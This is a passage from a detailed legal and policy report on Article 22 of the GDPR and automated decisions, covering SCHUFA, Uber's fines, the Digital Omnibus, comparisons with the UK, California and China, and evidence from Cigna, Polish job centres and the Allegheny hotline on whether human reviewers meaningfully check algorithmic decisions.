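Credit agencies had often refused to explain their scores by claiming trade secrecy. Under the 2025 ruling, an agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the person's. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks.

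German courts were slower to help consumers. In the title of *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) accuses them of following a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU principle that national courts must make EU rights effective. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court rejected the bureau's blanket defence of trade secrecy and held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. The court also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. An appeal court in Dresden must now hear the four cases again.

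A borrower rarely knows how heavily a bank relied on her score, so the *SCHUFA* ruling would be almost useless to her if she had the burden of proving it.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations.

The contract exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so a company cannot rely on this exception if it has an effective and less intrusive alternative. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 40 applications has a less intrusive alternative, because its staff could read them.

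Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Germany's automated tax assessments and France's 2018 statute on administrative algorithms depend on this exception. The exception gives governments considerable freedom because they can write the laws that authorise their own software.

*Explicit consent* must be clear and freely given. A bank that refuses to consider anyone who withholds consent will struggle to show that its customers consented freely.

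Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't specify them. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, which a company can use for an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

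When the contract or consent exception applies, Article 22 works more like a right of appeal than a requirement that a human decide, because a human usually gets involved after the decision, and only if the person affected asks. A company could lawfully automate a million decisions a year and employ a small team to deal with the few thousand people who object.

A company that violates Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber suspended drivers when its software suspected fraud or their ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed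 low. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these decisions.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Even a temporary suspension cost them income, which helps to explain why the authority treated it as significant. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that such decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Article 22 requires less than this when an exception applies, because a review after the decision can then be enough.

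Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR. Uber has appealed, and told the news agency that its policies include human reviews. The regulator says the violations have stopped.

### A loan application

An example shows how the parts of Article 22 apply together. Suppose a woman asks a German bank, where an employee confirms a refusal every ten seconds, to lend her €15,000 to replace her car. A credit bureau sends the bank a score, the bank's model combines it with her income and recommends refusal, and the employee clicks to confirm.

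The refusal is a decision about a human being. It also counts as significantly affecting her, because recital 71 lists the refusal of an online credit application as an example.

She then has to show that the decision was solely automated. The employee gets through 300 refusals in 50 minutes, or ten seconds each, which is too fast to consider anyone's circumstances. If she can obtain the bank's log, she has a good argument that the click was a formality. She could also use *SCHUFA* to argue that the bureau's score was itself an automated decision. That argument would be weaker if the score had little weight in the bank's model and she was refused mainly because of her income.

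The bank would probably reply that automation was necessary for the contract. That would be hard to show if it received only 300 applications a day and a few more employees could read them properly. If she had ticked a box consenting to an automated decision, the bank would also have to show that she could have chosen a human decision instead. The bank might rely on a German provision about credit scoring, but in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR.

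If one of these defences succeeded, the bank could keep its automated process but would have to let her contest the refusal with a human. If they all failed, the refusal would be unlawful. She could complain to the data protection authority, and claim compensation if she could prove that the violation harmed her. She would not be entitled to the loan, and an employee could spend half an hour on her file, reach the same result as the model and lawfully refuse her again.

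A newer EU law, the 2023 consumer credit directive, gives her an easier option. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the lender's assessment of her *involves* automated processing of her data, so she does not have to prove that the employee's click was meaningless.

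### What the article does not cover

Most of what a board or chief executive does falls outside Article 22, because decisions such as mergers and budgets are about companies or money rather than individuals. If an AI made these decisions, nobody could use the article to require a human to consider them.

Article 22 protects only natural persons, so it would not apply to the cancellation of a university's research grant. Nor would it apply, even in Europe, if five directors approved the sale of a medical-devices division without reading the proposal. If a bank refuses a business loan, the article may protect a sole trader but not a large company.

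Article 22 also doesn't cover general rules, even when they affect many people. Suppose an AI recommends that a bank raise its minimum credit score from 600 to 650, and the bank does so without any human considering the change. As a result, the bank refuses another 8,000 people a year. Each refusal is a decision about an individual, but the choice of 650 is not. The bank could therefore comply by having employees carefully review all 8,000 applications, even though no human had considered the threshold they were applying.

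An AI that picks 50 employees for dismissal is making decisions about individuals, so Article 22 applies if no human is meaningfully involved. If an AI instead decides to close a factory with 900 workers, it has made a business decision about the factory rather than about individual workers. A human may have to consider the resulting dismissals, but the closure may leave little to decide.

Unless an exception applied, Article 22 could therefore stop an AI that ran a European company from dismissing a sales manager without a human's involvement, while leaving it free to choose the company's markets, set its prices and buy a competitor.

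Police and prosecutors mostly follow a separate EU directive. It also bans solely automated decisions with adverse effects on people, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

### The plan to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 to describe when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban.

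Rewording the ban as a permission would probably matter less than it seems to, because a rule that bans automated decisions except in three situations permits the same decisions as one that allows them only in those situations. The more important change was to the contract exception. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

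The Commission's text would remove the car buyer's best reply to the bank, which is that automation is unnecessary because employees could read 300 applications. The bank would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, but a lender always has to decide whether to lend.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states. The Council seemed to abandon the change in its first draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that changes to the structure of Article 22 "appear to have been removed". In *The Digital Omnibus*, it described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present".

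The draft of 21 May 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amends Article 22. It restores the wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which the Court of Justice has interpreted as a ban. It also keeps the three exceptions and the right to human intervention. But under recital 38, the fact that a human could also make the decision "does not prevent" a company from automating it.

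Recital 38 also tells companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. A bank would have to ask whether a model that used less of a customer's data would be as effective, but not whether an employee could make the decision as well.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them as an article does. A judge who thought "necessary" plainly required a strict test could give recital 38 little weight if the article itself did not repeat the point. Lawyers for banks would still quote it routinely. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog that favoured bolder reform, complains that several changes to the GDPR were dropped and that what remained of them mostly moved into recitals and regulators' guidance.

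The Council's next draft left recital 38 and the amendment to Article 22 unchanged, according to the Council of the European Union's note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The note lists 17 ways the draft would simplify the rules on data protection and cookies. None concerns automated decisions, so the governments' negotiators may not have regarded the amendment as a major change.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's main points as the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. The drafts from May and June are a good guide to what the Council wants for Article 22, though the final position may word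 it differently.

Parliament has not yet settled its position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties text proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to finish in February 2027, after which it will negotiate with the Council. Recital 38, on which a bank might rely, is still a draft, and the current Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

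### Britain, California and China

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent for most solely automated decisions. It can usually rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, such as its legitimate business interests.

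In return, it must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old approach still mostly applies to decisions that use sensitive data. These require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

The British bank could therefore refuse the car buyer automatically without showing that this was necessary, but she could still ask for a human to review the refusal. She would have much the same protection in Germany if the bank there successfully relied on the contract exception. The two systems differ more when a company has neither a contract with the person nor their consent. For example, a fraud-prevention service that automatically blacklists people could justify doing so much more easily in Britain.

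The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22A, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the use of personal data to predict or assess things about someone. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to decide whether a ten-second click is enough.

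California has chosen an opt-out. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and loans. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must notify people before using it and generally let them opt out, but can often instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Many loan applicants will not benefit, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal law on financial privacy.

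China also allows automated decisions by default. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires them to be transparent and fair. When a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can reject the decision if it was made only by automated means.

| Place | Can software alone make a significant decision about someone? | What can the person demand? |
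|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, unless a contract, law or explicit consent allows it | An explanation and, under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention |
| United Kingdom | Usually yes, but with strict limits if it uses sensitive data | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it |
| California, from 2027 | Yes, after notice | An opt-out, or in many cases an appeal to a human |
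| China | Yes, until the person refuses | An explanation and a decision that is not solely automated |

Whether a law bans automated decisions by default or only gives people a right to object matters most for people who never complain. A Chinese borrower who does not know that software refused her loan has no reason to object. A European borrower is also unlikely to complain if she doesn't know, but the regulator can still fine the bank for breaking the ban.

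## What counts as meaningful human involvement?

Regulators in the EU and Britain treat human involvement in a decision as meaningful if a competent person considers the case before the decision takes effect and can change the result. Most companies can find an employee who nominally fits this description, but proving that the employee actually considered the case is much harder. Uber lost the leading case on this point mainly because it had so little proof.

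A bank that uses software to make loan decisions doesn't need to rely on any of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR if it can show that its loan officers are meaningfully involved in those decisions.

### What regulators look for

Under the 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to oversee it and should consider all the relevant data. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decisions are still solely automated.

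Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a more detailed draft on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer needs discretion to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. She must review each decision before the company applies it. A manager who opens one file in 20 therefore leaves the other 19 decisions solely automated. Neither designing the system nor entering the data counts as involvement.

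The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the draft will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pays more attention to the reviewer's working conditions. Its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. He sees at once that the system has flagged the wrong person, and he has the authority to overrule it, but nobody has ever shown him how to correct the error. The draft also warns that reviewers may hesitate to overrule an algorithm if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

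The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. The three regulators' tests overlap a good deal:

| What the reviewer needs | European guidelines (2017) | ICO draft (2026) | Dutch guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Also freedom to use that authority without punishment |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowledge of both the subject and the algorithm, if necessary from a team |
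| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | Also relevant facts that the algorithm did not have |
| Time | No specific requirement | Review before the decision takes effect | Enough time for the kind of decision, with no fixed minimum |
| Evidence | A record of how far and when humans take part | A record of how the human was involved | Monitoring, including of override rates |

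The regulators differ most on what information the reviewer should be able to consider. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an HR manager reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system before she warns an employee about lateness. In a similar example in the Dutch draft, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. If the HR manager checked only that the system had recorded four late arrivals, she might pass the British test, but the Dutch authority would ask whether she could have taken such an appointment into account. The Dutch approach seems better, because a reviewer who sees only the data the system used can catch a faulty calculation but will often miss the reason for making an exception.

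The German bank employee who confirms 300 loan refusals in 50 minutes probably has the necessary authority, since he can click "reject" instead of "confirm". He may also be an experienced loan officer, but at ten seconds a file he doesn't have enough time. Giving each file six minutes would take 30 hours, or about a day's work for four employees. The bank would lose much of what it saved by automating, which helps explain why companies are tempted to describe a ten-second check as human review.

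Employers seem to misjudge quite often whether humans are meaningfully involved in their hiring decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that many of the employers had described their software as supporting decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement and the tools themselves were rejecting candidates.

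### How to tell whether a reviewer is reading

Data Protection Report (2019) recounts the ICO's view that companies should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated, though routine agreement alone is not enough to make them so.

A language model can now write the notes that would be the obvious evidence of human involvement. The Dutch consultation draft suggests two better checks. An organisation can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, and then compare the results. It can also add people the algorithm did not select to the cases under review.

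Suppose a benefits office's model flags 90 claims as possible fraud, and the office adds ten ordinary claims at random without telling the reviewer which they are. If she marks all 100 as suspicious, she is probably not reading them. If she clears most of the ten and confirms nearly all of the 90, there is good evidence that she agrees with the model because she has assessed the claims. Without the ten added claims, a reviewer who reads the files and one who doesn't might have identical approval records.

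The final Dutch guidance calls for monitoring that includes override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Override rates are easier to collect than the results of planted cases but harder to interpret. If an employer set a target for them, reviewers might also reject sound recommendations to meet it.

The data protection authority raised concerns about the software that the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, used to select cases. According to the tax service's published policy response, one concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the service could not yet show that it did.

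Reviewers can also read everything and still defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, even when it contradicts one's own observations. The Dutch draft gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then sees that software has given the applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer has only an impression to set against a precise number, and may start to doubt it. Showing the score after the interviewer has written down an opinion would probably help, and takes very little effort.

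People sometimes make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm that they know to be more accurate than they are, particularly when it makes decisions about human beings. A reviewer who overrules a good model out of prejudice would meet most of the regulators' criteria for meaningful involvement, but the applicant would be worse off. These criteria concern whether a human had real influence, while other law, mainly on discrimination, covers bad uses of that influence.

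### Uber's fraud reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has examined human review in more detail than any other court. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and they argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that the software only applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the employees to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

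Uber won in the district court in 2021. The law firm De Clercq reports that closing an account required a unanimous decision by two employees, and that the court accepted Uber's explanation as showing meaningful human intervention.

The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023 in three of the drivers' cases. Uber had not explained how the humans influenced these decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court could find no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after the first warning and based its decision on that conversation. On this evidence, Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

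The other driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Uber's procedure looks respectable by the standards of the regulators' lists. Two people had to agree, and under the protocol they had to look beyond the software. The district court largely accepted this description, while the Court of Appeal wanted to know what had happened in the actual cases. The Court of Appeal's approach is much more useful against nominal sign-off, because almost any company can write a good protocol.

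The ruling also has a weakness, because a fraud analyst can study a driver's trip records for an hour without phoning him, and the right to give one's point of view is a separate safeguard from human intervention under the GDPR. If the court meant that a reviewer must always speak to the person, it went further than the regulators do. The ruling makes more sense if an interview is one way to prove that a review took place. A company could presumably also use dated case notes, or figures showing how often its team dismissed the software's warnings.

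The court decided a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Drivers in Britain had asked about their "fraud probability scores", their earnings profiles and how Ola's system allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator, the court held that Ola was wrong to refuse, and that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision. This case is less informative about what reviewers must do, but without such information a driver would struggle to find out whether anyone had reviewed the decision.

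The Uber drivers did not quickly get what they wanted after winning on appeal. ADCU, a drivers' union, reported that the Amsterdam District Court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The much larger fine that Uber received in August 2026 gives little further guidance on how thorough a review has to be. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations it penalised, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority (CNIL). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its appeal might therefore produce a ruling on how much its reviewers did, at least for the drivers who permanently lost their accounts.

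### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight from the design stage. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many that assess people for jobs, loans or public benefits. Systems that advise a board on strategy or acquisitions are not listed as high-risk, so these rules would not affect most executive decisions.

Article 14 is mainly for *providers*, the companies that develop the systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

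- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case; and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It generally also has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Such a log could help a loan applicant prove that an employee approved her refusal in ten seconds, provided it recorded the employee's clicks. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

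These requirements resemble the regulators' tests under the GDPR but have a different purpose. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require oversight of the system and do not generally require a human to make each decision. A bank could let a model decide 5,000 loan applications a day while three trained employees watched for unusual patterns, reversed results that looked wrong and switched the model off if it malfunctioned. That might well satisfy the AI Act, but nearly all the decisions would still be solely automated under the GDPR, so the bank would need to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22.

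The AI Act comes closest to requiring a human decision when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must generally verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if separate verification would be disproportionate.

The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to enforce. An on-screen warning from the provider or a training course run by the deployer would be evidence of awareness, but a trained reviewer can still accept the system's output too readily. Article 14 makes the provider partly responsible for the interface, so a screen with "approve" already selected might be a design fault as well as a sign of a careless reviewer.

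None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The original start date for most of them was 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment adopted on 8 July and in force from 27 July postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as those used as parts of lifts or medical devices. Until then, a European who wants a human to consider her case must rely mainly on the GDPR and on laws for particular sectors.

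### Laws that say who must decide

Some newer laws require a human to make specific decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, whether employed or self-employed. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because the platform can't rely on the worker's consent or the needs of the contract. It also covers temporary suspensions, which Uber has defended as usually brief. Platforms can reasonably object that if a stolen account is being used to pick up passengers at 3 a.m., software can block it at once, while a human might take an hour. A platform could keep reviewers on duty all night, but that would be expensive for a small company.

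The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The ICO and the Dutch authority can only recommend most of these measures. Under the directive, a worker can also demand a written explanation when a platform closes an account, and can request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks.

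Article 10(5) does not specify how much the human has to do. A platform could argue that two employees in Kraków who approve every recommendation are human beings taking a decision. A court would probably reject this argument for much the same reasons as the Amsterdam court did, since otherwise a platform could comply just by putting an employee's name on each decision.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. One private party generally can't sue another directly under a directive, so in a country that missed the deadline, a driver whose account was closed by software would usually have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. Courts must still interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

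California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by requiring the human to be a qualified professional. When a health insurer uses software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

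California already required a licensed professional to make such denials before the bill passed. A 2023 ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna illustrates why the bill added more detail. It reported that Cigna's doctors had used a computer system to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A doctor had signed each of those rejections, so a rule about who must sign would not have prevented them.

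SB 1120 addresses this by naming a decision-maker and listing what that person must consider. Nobody can consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a log recording a review of that length would be strong evidence of a violation. The state's insurance regulators can act on such evidence without waiting for a patient to obtain it. A patient also has a better remedy than the loan applicant in Germany, because she can usually ask for an independent medical review. If the reviewers find the treatment necessary, the insurer must cover it.

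New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act became law in December 2024. As first enacted, it restricted state agencies' use of automated systems for decisions such as those on public benefits unless the systems were subject to "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained in its use, and have the authority to change its decisions.

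The legislature amended the act in early 2025 and seems to have removed the general requirement of human review. The amended act focuses on disclosure, including an inventory of the state's AI systems, and on protecting public employees' existing rights. A New Yorker may therefore be able to look up which system an agency uses, but the act would not entitle her to have a human consider her claim.

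## Do human reviewers change what the machine decides?

Human reviewers change some of a machine's decisions, but they don't reliably correct the wrong ones. Results vary a lot between workplaces. Reviewers did well at a child-abuse hotline, where they had their own information about each family. They seem to have done almost nothing at an American insurer, where doctors signed refusals without seeing patients' records. This field evidence dates from before 2025 and concerns simple scoring and matching tools, which could not produce arguments for their answers as a language model can.

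### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk entered each person's details and answers to a set of questions, each worth up to eight points, and the total determined the profile. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of people were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III lost access to most job programmes and could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

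The system was meant to advise the clerks, who had the final say, but they changed fewer than one result in 100. HIIG reports that many clerks treated the computer as the real decision-maker, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

But this figure understates the clerks' influence, because some of them adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, and a clerk who knew the system could presumably choose one that led to a better profile. She would then appear in the statistics as agreeing with the computer, because an override rate doesn't measure any influence people have before the machine produces its answer.

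### Cigna's doctors

Doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denied claim, according to a 2023 ProPublica investigation. Cigna's PXDX system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

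One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours. The company's figures cover only denials, so they do not show how often a doctor disagreed with the system, but a doctor who sees no records has hardly any basis for disagreeing.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they never kept anyone from getting care.

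Cigna refused to cover a blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, leaving him with a $350 bill even though the test had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal before an outside reviewer overturned it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cost helps explain why Cigna wanted such quick reviews. According to former executives, processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, which it estimated would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more. If regulators had made the doctors read the files, Cigna might have gone back to paying for the test.

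### The child-abuse hotline

The best field evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

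A software fault then made the tool display some wrong scores. Most were only slightly wrong, but researchers could not ethically have planted even these errors in real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the correct scores and compare them with what the staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into cases scored too low led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% for the others, which suggests that staff had identified families who needed help.

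The tool had some influence on which cases the staff investigated. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before they had the tool and 71% afterwards, while the total share of cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

The results for mistaken mandatory flags are less impressive than they first seem, because staff still investigated most of these families and the flag may have led to some unnecessary visits. But a family just below the cut-off may still be at high risk, so investigating it was not necessarily a mistake.

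De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a major reason the staff succeeded. The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the county's records, which were often correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also done the job without a score before 2016. The study could not test these explanations, and it does not show whether someone who learned the job with the tool would have caught as many errors. By contrast, a Cigna doctor had the same legal power to disagree but had neither the patient's records nor time to read them.

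### What experiments have found

Experiments give researchers more control than a software fault does, but participants usually have less at stake. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias.

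In the second experiment, 904 members of the public showed *selective adherence*, meaning they tended to follow advice when it fit a stereotype. They were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

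The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm that discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to avoid the bias, but it may return as memories of the scandal fade.

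In 2024, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring and lending decisions. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at a task or repaid more money. About a third had no AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

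The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, although they knew it could lead them to discriminate. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the main problem *algorithm aversion*, or reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

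This weak influence still changed who got hired or funded. Participants without an AI slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic one turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because participants overruled it to choose the kinds of applicants they already preferred. In its summary, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

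In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to overrule the AI. A reviewer with full authority to disagree might not use that authority if she thinks her employer would prefer the AI's answer.

Newer experiments have found that people defer more. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified job applicants. When the AI's recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. The applicants' equal qualifications may explain much of this, because participants had little other reason to prefer anyone.

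A trial with doctors is more worrying because some of the AI's advice was wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All of them had completed a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, but it resembles the work of an official reading a fluent, well-argued recommendation more closely than the older studies do.

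### What a low override rate means

A low override rate can mean that reviewers defer to the machine or that the machine is seldom wrong. Three numbers determine the rate: how often the machine makes a mistake (*e*), what share of its mistakes the reviewer corrects (*c*), and what share of its right answers she wrongly overturns (*f*). The override rate is then:

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An employer usually knows only the result of this sum, and many combinations of the three numbers can produce the same result. The table gives invented examples, each with 10,000 decisions.

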